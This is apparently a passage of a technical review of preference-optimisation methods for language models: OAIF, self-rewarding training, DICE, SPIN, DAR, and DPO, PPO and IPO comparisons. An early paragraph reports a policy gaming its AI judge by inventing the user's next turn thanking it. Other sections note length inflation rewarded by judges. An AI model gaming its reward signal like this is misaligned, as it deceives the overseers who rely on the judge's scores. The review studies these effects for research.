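Guo and colleagues tested replacing the judge with a reward model. Online DPO with RLAIF's reward model beat RLAIF but won less than 30% of comparisons with OAIF. OAIF and this version of online DPO used the same loss and sampled from the current policy, so the labeller is the likely cause of the gap. Guo and colleagues attribute it to the reward model being frozen, and so unable to adapt when the policy produces new kinds of response. That is plausible, but another, simpler explanation is that a reward model trained on a finite number of the judge's labels is an imperfect copy of the judge, even for familiar responses.

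A prompted judge is also easier to redirect than a conventional reward model, which would need new labels and another round of training. When Guo and colleagues told the judge to prefer answers that were "helpful and short", the policy's average length fell from about 120 tokens to 90. "Helpful and very short" reduced it to 40. Quality scores also fell, from 4.08 to 3.72 and 3.26 respectively, though even the shortest answers scored slightly above the supervised model's 3.19.

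This flexibility was useful when the policy learned to exploit the judge. In early runs, the policy began writing the user's next turn, in which the user thanked it for being very helpful. Guo and colleagues fixed this by adding a sentence to the judge's prompt telling it not to count such responses as helpful. This kind of fix can address only exploits that someone has noticed.

### The policy as its own judge

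Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) removed the separate judge in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*. They argued that a reward model trained on human preferences and then frozen limits what the policy can learn, because it cannot improve as the policy does. A policy that judges its own responses may become a better judge as it gets better at following instructions, because judging a response is itself an instruction-following task.

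The first model in the series, M1, was Meta's base model Llama 2 70B, fine-tuned on 3,200 human-written answers from the Open Assistant dataset and 1,630 examples of how to judge an answer. Two rounds of iterative DPO then produced M2 and M3. In each round, the current model wrote four responses to each new prompt and judged them, and these judged responses were used to train the next model.

The judge prompt awards up to five points, added one at a time:

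- one if the response is relevant;
- another if it addresses a substantial part of the question;
- a third if it answers the basic question usefully;
- a fourth if it is well organised and written from the viewpoint of an AI assistant;
- a fifth if it is expertly tailored to the user.

The model writes a justification of up to 100 words and then a score, and Yuan and colleagues averaged three scores per response. The prompt's wording strongly affected the judgements. Before it was trained as a judge, the supervised model agreed with human rankings of response pairs 65.1% of the time with this prompt, but only 26.6% of the time with one that described the same five-point scale as a list of alternatives.

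| Model | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo | Length of responses relative to M1 | Agreement with human rankings, as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, no judge training | | | 65.1% |
| M1 | 9.9% | 1.0 | 78.7% |
| M2 | 15.4% | 1.4 | 80.4% |
| M3 | 20.4% | 2.3 | 81.7% |

The win rates come from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 compares each answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. In direct comparisons, also judged by GPT-4, M2 beat M1 by 55.5% to 11.7%, and M3 beat M2 by 47.7% to 12.5%. Yuan and colleagues also preferred the later models in their own blind ratings on 50 instructions. But the responses more than doubled in length, and they acknowledge that this may have helped the later models.

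The policy's accuracy as a judge rose by 16.6 points, of which 13.6 came from training on the supervised judge examples. The supervised model had written those examples, but Yuan and colleagues kept only the ones whose scores agreed with human rankings. The two rounds of self-training added the other 3 points, and part of that gain could be chance because the test set had only 541 examples. The evidence that the judge improved itself is therefore much weaker than the evidence that the policy's answers improved.

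Self-rewarding training built its preference pairs without an external labeller, but it still used other models and some outside preferences. A fixed Llama 2-Chat model wrote the new prompts, and Anthropic's Claude 2 compared checkpoints to decide when each round should stop.

### Ranking by DPO's implicit reward

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, took up Rafailov and colleagues' question of whether a DPO-trained policy could improve by ranking its own responses with its implicit reward, and named their method DICE. They took a model that had already been through DPO, sampled 16 responses to each prompt, and scored them with

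$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_{t-1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{t-2}(y\mid x)} - \alpha\,|y|$$

where $\pi_{t-1}$ is the latest policy, $\pi_{t-2}$ the one before it, and $|y|$ the length of the response. The rest of the round is ordinary iterative DPO, with $\pi_{t-1}$ as the new reference policy.

Without the length penalty, the chosen responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the rejected ones, so Chen and colleagues searched for the value of $\alpha$ that would bring the average difference close to zero. They also mixed the new pairs with a tuned proportion of pairs from the original preference dataset, so that the policy would not forget what it had learned from that data.

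The next table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, statistically corrected for response length. Both starting models had already been trained with DPO on UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses rated by GPT-4.

| Training after the initial DPO | Zephyr, 7B | Llama 3, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 18.2% |
| Two more rounds on the original pairs | 5.0% | 21.0% |
| Two rounds with the policy as prompted judge | 14.1% | 21.8% |
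| Two rounds of DICE | 20.7% | 27.6% |

DICE outperformed the prompted self-judge on both models, but this did not fully test Yuan and colleagues' method because the policy had not been trained as a judge. The self-judge's whole-number scores from 0 to 5 also distinguish poorly between good responses, whereas the implicit reward can rank any two responses with different probability ratios.

Yet the implicit reward alone contributed little to the first round's gain on Zephyr. With neither the length penalty nor the old pairs, one round raised the corrected win rate from 12.7% to 13.3%. Adding the length penalty brought it to 18.9%, and adding the old pairs as well brought it to 19.0%. Without the penalty, the raw win rate still rose from 10.7% to 15.4%, but largely because the policy had learned to write longer responses, which GPT-4 rewarded.

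Chen and colleagues also compared the implicit reward with two separate reward models on 500 pairs of Zephyr's responses. The implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o's preferences 69.8% of the time, compared with 62.4% for a reward model trained on the same data and 65.6% for one trained on 555,000 preferences. This is evidence that a policy can be a competitive judge of its own outputs. However, the pairs came from the preference data for DICE's first round, where the method keeps the responses that its length-adjusted reward ranks furthest apart. That selection would have excluded pairs with similar implicit rewards, which are harder for the implicit reward to rank correctly.

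### SPIN, where the demonstration always wins

Another way to avoid a reward model is to decide in advance which answer in each pair is preferred. *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024; a different group from DICE's) introduced SPIN, which pairs every answer in a supervised fine-tuning dataset with the model's own answer to the same prompt and always treats the dataset's answer as the chosen one. The paper presents this as a game in which the new policy learns to distinguish the dataset's answers from the previous policy's imitations, then generates the imitations for the next round.

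The loss is DPO's, with the previous policy $\pi_t$ as reference, a coefficient $\lambda$ in place of $\beta$, the demonstration as $y_w$ and a sample from $\pi_t$ as $y_l$. If training in each round reaches the exact optimum, the policy changes according to

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x) \propto \pi_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\mathrm{data}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

where $p_{\mathrm{data}}$ is the distribution of the demonstrations. Suppose the demonstrations give answer A 80% of the time, the policy gives it 50% of the time, and $\lambda$ is 2. One round raises the policy's figure to 67%, and a second raises it to 74%. It approaches 80% and stops there, because at that point neither player can distinguish a demonstration from an imitation.

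SPIN raised the average score of a supervised fine-tuned Mistral 7B over six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16 in four rounds, while further supervised fine-tuning on the original dataset added less than 1 point. SPIN roughly matched DPO trained on 62,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4 after one round and surpassed it after two. These are good results for a method with no preference labels, but the demonstrations came from UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated with OpenAI's models, so the "human" answers that SPIN always preferred were written by a stronger AI system.

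Swamy and colleagues proved that SPIN in a simplified form is the same as supervised fine-tuning. Their version uses a linear loss, which rewards a wider margin at a constant rate, and draws the rejected response from the current policy at every update. Leaving out the constant $\lambda$, its gradient has two parts:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\mathrm{data}}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\big]$$

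The reference policy has dropped out because it does not depend on $\theta$. The left-hand term is exactly the gradient of supervised fine-tuning. The other is zero:

$$\sum_{y'}\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x) = \sum_{y'}\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y'\mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0$$

If training pushes down the probability of every sample in proportion to how often the policy produces it, the updates cancel on average, because the probabilities must still sum to one. This holds whatever the network can express. Fresh samples help only if something distinguishes the good ones from the bad ones, which linear SPIN does not do.

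The proof does not cover SPIN as Chen and colleagues ran it. They chose the logistic loss because a linear one can fall without limit, and they generated new samples only once per round. Every pair has the same weight at the start of a round, so the first update is, on average, a supervised update. After that, the weights become unequal and the samples no longer come from the current model. The linear form has no advantage over supervised fine-tuning, so any advantage SPIN has must come from these two differences.

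### Where self-labelling levels off

SPIN's average gain was 2.66 points in the first round and 1.32 in the second, and it approached zero by the fourth. The SPIN paper says that the demonstrations limit the model's performance. A later survey, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), likewise describes SPIN as imitation that recovers a policy at the level of the demonstrations. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) proposes T-SPIN, a successor intended to make this kind of self-play more stable.

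The other methods have no fixed target, but they also level off. DICE did not continue to improve beyond three rounds. Yuan and colleagues stopped at three models and expected the effect to saturate in practice.

The algebra of DICE suggests one reason. Suppose each round reaches the exact optimum, the labels follow the implicit reward according to Bradley-Terry, and there is no length penalty or mixing with old pairs. If the initial round of DPO took the policy from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ to $\pi_0$, the next two are

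$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\,\frac{\pi_0}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}, \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\,\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_0} \propto \pi_1\,\frac{\pi_0}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}$$

Each round repeats the update that the original preference data produced, and the ranking of responses never changes. The policy moves further from its starting point without any new information about what people prefer. This can still help a real network, because training on its own samples can extend what it learned from the old pairs to responses they did not cover. Once that benefit runs out, further rounds also amplify the errors in the original reward.

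A related problem appears in the version of self-rewarding that *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses, where the reward is the log probability of the response under the current policy. With that reward, DPO's closed form gives $\pi_{t+1} \propto \pi_t^{\,1+1/\beta}$. At $\beta = 1$, an answer that starts with a probability of 0.6 against a single alternative reaches 0.69 after one round, 0.84 after two and 0.96 after three. This helps if the likelier answer is usually the better one, but a wrong answer that starts out likelier also becomes more probable with each round. The written judgements that Yuan and colleagues used can differ from the policy's own probabilities, so this analysis applies to them only loosely.

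Yuan and colleagues' models improved least in mathematics and logic. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 60.3% for M1 to 57.7% for M3. Yuan and colleagues concluded that the method mainly helps a model make better use of knowledge it already has. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) also reports that existing self-rewarding methods do poorly on mathematics, and has the model judge individual reasoning steps instead of whole answers. It first trains the judge on step-level examples produced by tree search, filtering and annotation.

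Improving a model's judging has usually required help from outside the model. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) used Llama-3-70B-Instruct to score the judge examples and kept only those that ranked the chosen response above the rejected one for training. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) trained a judge by supervised fine-tuning and then DPO, and successfully used it to label data for other policies. Its stated goal, a model that keeps improving through its own feedback, remained unfinished.

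### Whether a prompted judge is a reward model

Guo and colleagues list "no RM needed" among OAIF's advantages over earlier online methods. This is correct in the sense that OAIF has no reward-model training stage. They did not train the judge on the preference dataset, so it has not been fitted to the older models' outputs in that dataset, and they can change its instructions instead of collecting new labels. A judge that compares pairs also need not score each response, so its preferences can be cyclic, although training with the DPO loss still fits a single score per response to them.

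The judge still functions as a reward model: a frozen network, separate from the policy, that turns responses into the policy's training signal. In OAIF's main experiments it was also larger than the policy and had to run twice for every pair. Its judgments depended on its own training and on the instructions in the prompt, and the policy could exploit weaknesses in either, as the invented thank-you messages showed.

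Other researchers use "judge" and "reward model" interchangeably. Yuan and colleagues describe their policy as "its own reward model". *LLMs-as-Judges* (2024), a survey, classes judges that guide training as reward modelling. *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* tests its judge on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. OAIF therefore still used a reward model but did not train one. DICE has a better claim to having no separate reward model, and SPIN needs no reward beyond the rule that the demonstration is preferred.

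The distinction became thinner still when judges began to give scores. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Advantage Regression*, objected that OAIF reduces everything a judge could say about two responses to a single choice. Their method, DAR, has the judge score each response separately. It samples $K$ responses to a prompt and computes each one's *advantage*, $A$, which is its score minus the average of the $K$ scores. The objective is to raise the expected advantage while paying two KL penalties, one with weight $\alpha$ for moving away from the reference policy and another with weight $\beta$ for moving away from the current policy $\pi_t$. As in DPO's derivation, the best policy has a closed form:

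$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}\;\pi_t(y\mid x)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{A(x,y)}{\alpha+\beta}\right)$$

DAR then trains the policy to imitate $\pi^*$. The available samples come from $\pi_t$, so each one is weighted by the ratio of $\pi^*$ to $\pi_t$:

$$w(x,y) = \left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}\exp\!\left(\frac{A(x,y)}{\alpha+\beta}\right)$$

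The loss is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the policy's own samples, multiplied by these weights.

He and colleagues tested ten language models as judges and found that separate scores agreed with human preferences more often than direct comparisons did in every case where both were available. With GPT-4 as judge, separate scores agreed 76.1% of the time on TL;DR and 79.1% on harmlessness, compared with 72.9% and 55.6% for direct comparisons. These results may understate how well a pairwise judge can do, because of how the study handled position bias. It measured agreement in each order and averaged the two percentages, whereas Guo and colleagues' OAIF averages the judge's probabilities before choosing a winner. For example, if a judge gives the better response a probability of 0.7 in one order and 0.4 in the other, the study counts the judge as right half the time, while OAIF averages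 the two to 0.55 and chooses the better response.

Qwen2-72B-Instruct judged Qwen2-7B's responses during training, and GPT-4 Turbo then compared the trained models' responses with the starting model's. DAR won 98.3% of comparisons on TL;DR, 92.7% on helpfulness and 85.8% on harmlessness. Online DPO with pairwise labels from the same judge won 78.5%, 89.8% and 83.6%. Fine-tuning on the best-scoring of several samples won 98.1% on TL;DR, but its summaries were much longer.

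The fine detail in the scores may explain less of DAR's success than He and colleagues imply. DAR rescales advantages to a standard deviation of 1 and caps the weights. In their tests on helpfulness, the best settings were $\alpha+\beta = 0.05$ and a cap of 20. If the policy is still close to the reference, a response only 0.15 standard deviations above average already reaches the cap, and one the same distance below average gets a weight of 0.05. At these settings, DAR comes close to keeping the above-average samples and discarding the rest.

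He et al. call DAR "RL-free" because it needs neither PPO nor a value network. They also describe it as a "proper on-policy learning approach" and speak of "directly employing LLMs as reward models". DAR samples from the current policy, scores the samples with a separate network, subtracts a baseline and raises the probability of responses that did better than expected. They derived it from advantage-weighted regression, which is a reinforcement-learning algorithm. DAR does leave out the policy-gradient estimator. Its weights are always positive, so a bad response loses probability only because better ones gain it. If the absence of PPO is enough to make DAR RL-free, the label describes the choice of optimiser, not how much of the RLHF loop has returned.

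## Experiments that change only where the responses come from (2024)

By the spring of 2024, DPO with fresh responses had beaten offline DPO in many experiments, but those experiments had usually changed the labeller or the prompts too. Four studies that year looked more closely at the source of the gain. Two compared DPO with PPO, and two varied the sampling while holding more of the procedure constant. The models they trained had 770 million to 34 billion parameters and are now small and old, so the results are better evidence about how training works than about how much a current model would gain.

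### DPO against PPO

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked why DPO led on academic benchmarks when ChatGPT and Claude relied on PPO. (This is not the Xu group that named iterative DPO.) They first proved that any policy PPO can reach from a preference dataset also minimises the DPO loss, but that PPO cannot reach some of the policies that minimise it.

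Their example has three responses, to which the reference policy gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The data contain one comparison, in which the first response beats the second. If the policy gives these two responses probabilities $a$ and $b$, the DPO loss is $\log\big(1 + (b/a)^\beta\big)$. The loss is lowest when $b = 0$, for any $a > 0$, so a policy that gives the first response a probability of 0.1 and the third 0.9 fits the data perfectly. PPO cannot learn this policy, because the KL penalty is infinite if the third response has any probability.

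The example depends on the third response having zero probability, which DPO's derivation rules out. If that probability were even slightly above zero, a reward model could fit the single comparison, accidentally give the third response an enormous score, and lead an exact optimiser to the same bad policy. This agrees with the equivalence that Swamy and colleagues later proved. The methods still differ in practice. PPO trains on the policy's own responses, so if the third response becomes likely, it will appear in training and be subject to the KL penalty, whereas the DPO loss has no term for it. In a synthetic test with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO raised the probability of one response from 0.11 to 0.23 even though it was missing from the data. PPO kept such responses rare, although its reward model also misjudged them.

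The table gives Xu and colleagues' main results with Llama 2 7B (the first three rows) and Code Llama 34B (the last two). Each round of iterative DPO used the latest policy as the reference model.

| Task and measure | Supervised model | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogue, score from a separate reward model | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| SafeRLHF, share of safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
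| SafeRLHF, helpfulness relative to a published model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | +1.69 |
| APPS, introductory programming problems solved in five attempts | 38.6% | | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, competition problems solved | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

Iterative DPO restores the reward model and some fresh sampling but keeps the DPO loss. On dialogue, it closed about 60% of the gap between DPO and PPO. GPT-4 preferred PPO's responses in 36% of comparisons and iterative DPO's in 28%, and judged the other 36% ties. The policy gradient therefore seems to account for less than half of PPO's lead over DPO on this task. Because iterative DPO added the reward model and the sampling together, it is unclear how much each contributed to its gain over DPO.

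The programming tasks used no learned reward model. Test cases marked each program right or wrong for both methods, so a better reward model cannot explain why PPO won. Its advantage may have come from differences in sampling or tuning. PPO sampled programs continuously, while for APPS iterative DPO drew five programs per problem from the base model and used the dataset's solution as the chosen response when all five failed. PPO also depended on careful tuning. With a batch size of 64, it solved 18.0% of the introductory problems, far fewer than iterative DPO. Normalising the advantages, enlarging the batch and letting the reference policy slowly follow the trained one raised this to 44.4%.

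In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) matched the two methods more closely. Both started from Tülu 2 13B, a fine-tuned Llama 2, and used the same preference pairs. DPO trained the policy on the pairs directly, while PPO used them to train a reward model of the same size and then sampled responses to the prompts in the same dataset. Averaged over 11 benchmarks, PPO scored higher with all five datasets they compared, by 0.1 to 1.2 points and by 0.7 on average. Compared with DPO, it gained 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but lost 2.5 in truthfulness. The choice of dataset made a much larger difference, with average scores ranging from 51.5 to 61.0 across the 14 versions of the preference data that they tested with DPO.

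They also replaced PPO's 13-billion-parameter reward model with one of 70 billion. Using the larger model to select the best of 16 responses from the supervised model raised the average score by 10.3 points, compared with 5.8 for the smaller. Yet PPO training with the larger reward model produced a policy that averaged 62.8, compared with 62.2 with the smaller. Accuracy on GSM8K's mathematics problems rose from 53% to 58%, but most other scores barely changed.

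PPO's 0.7-point lead over DPO combines the effects of sampling, the reward model and the optimiser, as in the original comparison of the two methods. Ivison and colleagues did not train with the DPO loss on fresh samples, which would have shown how much of the lead remains without the policy gradient.

### The IPO loss

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind used the same loss for online and offline training. PPO was unsuitable because it is designed for samples from the current policy, so they chose identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues had proposed in 2023 as an alternative to DPO.

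IPO addresses DPO's tendency to keep widening the margin when a pair's label never varies. The Bradley-Terry model can fit such a pair only with an infinite gap in reward, so raising $\beta$ does not stop the widening. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) explains that removing the learned reward function from RLHF also removes a source of regularisation, so that DPO may end with a policy that always gives the same answer. IPO maximises the probability of winning a comparison instead of a reward:

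$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\;y'\sim\mu}\big[p(y \succ y')\big] - \tau\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $\mu$ is the policy that supplies the opposing responses, and $\tau$ plays the part of DPO's $\beta$. The solution has a familiar form, with a win rate in place of the reward:

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[p(y \succ y')\big]\right)$$

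A win rate cannot exceed 1, so no response can earn an infinite bonus. The formula also works without the Bradley-Terry model, which is why *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* describes IPO as free of a preference model. Inverting it, as in DPO's derivation, leads to a squared-error loss on preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\left[\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2\right]$$

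With $\tau = 0.1$, Tang and colleagues' default, the target margin is 5. (Their main text prints the target as $\beta/2$, but the appendix implies $1/(2\beta)$.) The loss is zero when the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one have grown by a factor of $e^5$, or about 148, and it rises again if training goes further. When labels conflict, the best fit is the average of their targets. If people prefer the first of two responses 75% of the time, three quarters of the labels have a target of 5 and one quarter have a target of −5, so the best fit for that pair alone is 2.5.

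*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that the target is a fixed improvement on the reference policy. If the reference policy makes the rejected response more than 148 times as likely as the chosen one, a policy with zero loss still prefers the rejected response. This resembles the defect that Yang and colleagues described for DPO and RLHF.

IPO's solution explicitly includes the source of the responses, $\mu$. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses IPO for this reason, to separate the effect of sampling from that of the reference policy. The dependence on $\mu$ also means that Tang and colleagues' two arms had slightly different goals, although they shared a loss. Offline IPO trains the policy to produce responses that are preferred to those in the dataset, while online IPO trains it to produce responses that are preferred to its current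 ones. According to the survey just mentioned, the online version is equivalent to Nash-MD, an algorithm for finding an equilibrium between competing policies.

A stronger opponent can make it easier to tell good responses apart. Suppose two good responses beat the dataset's typical response 95% and 99% of the time. At $\tau = 0.1$, the difference of 0.04 in win rate changes their relative odds by a factor of only 1.5. Under Bradley-Terry, they would beat an opponent midway between them in quality about 30% and 70% of the time, and the factor would be about 50. Some of online IPO's advantage could therefore come from better opponents. Tang and colleagues' later tests, on data from strong policies, are relevant to this possibility.

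### Online and offline training on equal terms

The experiment simulated human judgement with a large model, so that Tang and colleagues could measure true quality cheaply:

1. They took four existing sets of human comparisons, covering Reddit summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two chatbots.
2. They trained a "golden" preference model with 11 billion parameters on the human labels, then relabelled every pair with it. From then on, its judgements counted as the truth.
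3. In the offline arm, a policy of 770 million parameters trained with the IPO loss on the relabelled pairs.
4. In the online arm, a "proxy" preference model, also of 770 million parameters, learned from the same relabelled pairs. At every update the policy then sampled two responses to each prompt, the proxy picked the better one, and the IPO loss trained the policy on the result.
5. The golden model compared each policy's responses to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed baseline, a policy trained online with the golden model itself as labeller.

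Tang and colleagues plotted win rate against KL divergence from the supervised policy. Comparing runs at equal divergence is fairer, because a run that moves the policy further can score higher merely from training harder. They also gave offline training more chances by trying three learning rates, three values of $\tau$ and runs of 4,000 or 20,000 updates. For online training they used one configuration, taken from earlier work that had tuned it on the summarisation task.

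Online training was not certain to have an advantage. In most reinforcement learning, an agent that acts in the world receives true rewards that a fixed dataset lacks. Here the online policy received feedback only from a proxy trained on the offline arm's data, so sampling new responses added no information about the golden model's preferences.

In both arms, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell, the usual pattern of over-optimisation. Online training generally had a higher win rate at the same divergence, and it reached a higher peak on all four tasks. The difference was larger for summaries and helpfulness than for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena.

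This main result could come from fresh responses or from a better learned judge, because only the online arm had a separate preference model. This proxy took both responses as input together and was more accurate on the online run's samples than the offline policy's implicit reward. However, the offline arm was trained on the golden model's own labels, while the online arm had only the proxy's.

### The online run replayed in random order

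Tang and colleagues also tested the hypothesis that online training performs better because its data cover more kinds of response. They saved all the pairs from an online run, about 128,000 at 32 per update, with the proxy's labels. They confirmed that replaying the pairs in the original order from the same starting policy reproduces the run, since every update is the same, although missing one or two batches or splitting the same text into different tokens was enough to make the learning curves diverge. They then shuffled the pairs and trained on them offline with several hyper-parameter settings.

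The shuffled run used the same prompts, responses, labels and loss as the online run. Yet on three of the four tasks it did little better than ordinary offline training. On the fourth, Chatbot Arena, it came close to the online result.

For the three tasks, this is strong evidence that it matters *when* the policy sees each response. Coverage cannot explain the loss of performance, and neither can the labeller, since both runs used the proxy's labels. The shuffled run improved little on ordinary offline training, even though it had labels from a separate preference model and a wide range of model-generated responses. The test does not show that the proxy was unnecessary, because the fresh samples still needed a labeller. Testing whether the implicit reward could have labelled them equally well would require changing the labeller while keeping the sampling the same.

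Tang and colleagues attribute the effect to the online learner comparing only responses that are likely under its current policy. As a simplified example, suppose a pair from late in the run appears early in the shuffled run, when the policy gives each response a probability of one in a million. The policy can reach the target margin of 5 by making the worse response 148 times rarer. The loss on this pair then falls to zero, but the policy's output barely changes. If each response had a probability of 0.3 instead, making the worse one 148 times rarer would shift almost 0.3 of the total probability to other responses.

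Responses did not always have to come from the current policy. When Tang and colleagues shuffled the data only slightly, performance stayed the same, but it fell when they shuffled the data extensively. This favours regimes between offline and online DPO. In 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues again found that offline training performed worse in their semi-online experiments.

### Strong data, accurate classifiers and larger policies

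Random shuffling can move weak responses from the start of the online run to the end of the shuffled one, so offline training may simply need better responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues sampled both responses in each pair from the online policy after 4,000 updates, when its win rate was very high, and had the golden model label them. Offline training on these pairs for 20,000 updates produced a policy only slightly better than the supervised one.

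Tang and colleagues took this as a failure of the theory, which they read as predicting a policy better than the one that generated the data. IPO's formula does not quite imply that, because it reweights the supervised policy's probabilities, not those of the strong policy. But if the data cover every response, the formula does predict much more improvement than they found. They suspect this assumption fails in practice. These pairs had the strongest opponents of all, so the result also counts against the idea that strong opponents explain the online advantage.

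They then varied the two responses in each pair separately. The golden model labeled all four datasets and the loss was always IPO, so only the responses differed.

| Who wrote the two responses | Result of offline training |
|---|---|
| The original dataset, close to what the supervised policy writes | hard to beat |
| The supervised policy, and the online policy after 800 updates | about as good overall, with the order depending on the task |
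| The online policy after 800 updates, and after 4,000 | worse |
| The online policy after 4,000 updates, on both sides | worse |

The original pairs resembled the supervised policy's output because Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned that policy on both responses in every pair. Including at least one response close to the starting policy's output helped more than high quality or a strong contrast between the two responses. This comparison rules out differences in the labeller and supports the same explanation as the shuffled run. Pairs near the starting policy are on-policy for the first updates, so they allow at least one good step.

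Another hypothesis was that the online arm wins because its preference model classifies pairs more accurately than offline policies do. Proxy preference models did reach about 70% to 90% accuracy on their training pairs, while offline policies, used as classifiers through their implicit reward, peaked at about 70%. The proxy was also more accurate on the online run's samples, though its accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the proxy's training data. Among offline runs, however, accuracy had almost no correlation with win rate.

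Online policies were even worse classifiers, agreeing with the golden model on slightly less than half of the original pairs, but they wrote better responses than the offline policies. Tang and colleagues reason that an online policy has no fixed set of pairs to learn, because its responses change as it improves. Offline training improved classification mostly by making rejected responses less likely. It also made the chosen responses less likely, and by more than online training did, so it did not work by imitating good answers.

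No policy, online or offline, could rank pairs of its own responses significantly better than chance. An exactly optimal IPO policy would rank them perfectly if the golden model's preferences followed Bradley-Terry, so all the runs ended far from the theoretical optimum. The classification results show that making the policy a better classifier does not improve its responses. The labeller's accuracy may still matter, and Tang and colleagues expected a larger proxy to raise the online peak.

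A further experiment tested whether the contrastive loss was responsible by replacing it with a simpler one that imitates the better of two responses and ignores the other. Online training still beat ordinary offline training, except on Chatbot Arena, but offline training on the shuffled online data matched the online run. With this loss, the choice of responses therefore mattered, but not their order. This difference from IPO makes sense because imitating a good response is useful even if the policy would rarely have written it, whereas IPO can minimize its loss on two unlikely responses without changing what the policy writes.

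Finally, Tang and colleagues trained policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters against the same small proxy. Offline policies still trailed online ones and caught up only slowly, and they take this as evidence that scale does not remove the need for online sampling. Policies trained on shuffled online data did much better, closing most of their gap with online policies on two of the three tasks tested. Larger policies may therefore depend less on the order of the data and more on which responses it contains. Three sizes are too few to extrapolate to current models, and the larger runs used smaller batches and fewer steps.

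All of these experiments took their test prompts from the training set. The golden and proxy models also belonged to the same T5 family, so the proxy may have made fewer errors than a reward model would when predicting real people's preferences. Tang and colleagues consider an offline algorithm with a regularly refreshed dataset to be in effect an online one, and they did not conclude that offline losses must fail.

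### When fresh samples help

The Chatbot Arena exception suggests that the value of sampling depends on the task. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied that dependence directly in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. They distinguished between sampling from the current policy and using what they call a negative gradient, which is any update that explicitly lowers the probability of a bad response.

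| Method | Samples from the policy | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on chosen responses | no | no |
| Offline DPO and IPO | no | yes |
| Imitating the policy's own best samples | yes | no |
| PPO and REINFORCE | yes | yes |
| On-policy DPO | yes | yes |

They controlled how stale the data were by varying the number of responses sampled at a time while keeping each update's mini-batch at 64. With 64 samples, every update used fresh responses, and with 256, the last of four updates used responses from a policy three updates old. A reward model trained beforehand on preference pairs scored the samples at every setting. The labeller and the loss stayed the same within each comparison, as in Tang and colleagues' shuffled test.

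Three artificial tasks had rewards that depended only on the length of the response, so Tajwar and colleagues could check the true reward exactly:

- **Min Length** rewarded shorter responses, which the reference policy seldom wrote.
- **Mode Length** rewarded responses close to the average length of 203, which it wrote often.
- **Skew Length** also rewarded short responses, but 95% of the responses in the preference data came from a distribution of much shorter lengths, so the data overlapped little with what the reference policy wrote.

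Fresher samples helped PPO learn faster and reach shorter responses on Min Length, and their advantage in reward-model score was larger on Skew Length. On Mode Length, freshness made no significant difference. The pattern was similar for offline methods, with DPO clearly beating supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses in the two tasks with distant optima and tying with it on Mode Length. If the best responses are already common under the reference policy and in the preference data, imitation is enough and sampling new ones adds little.

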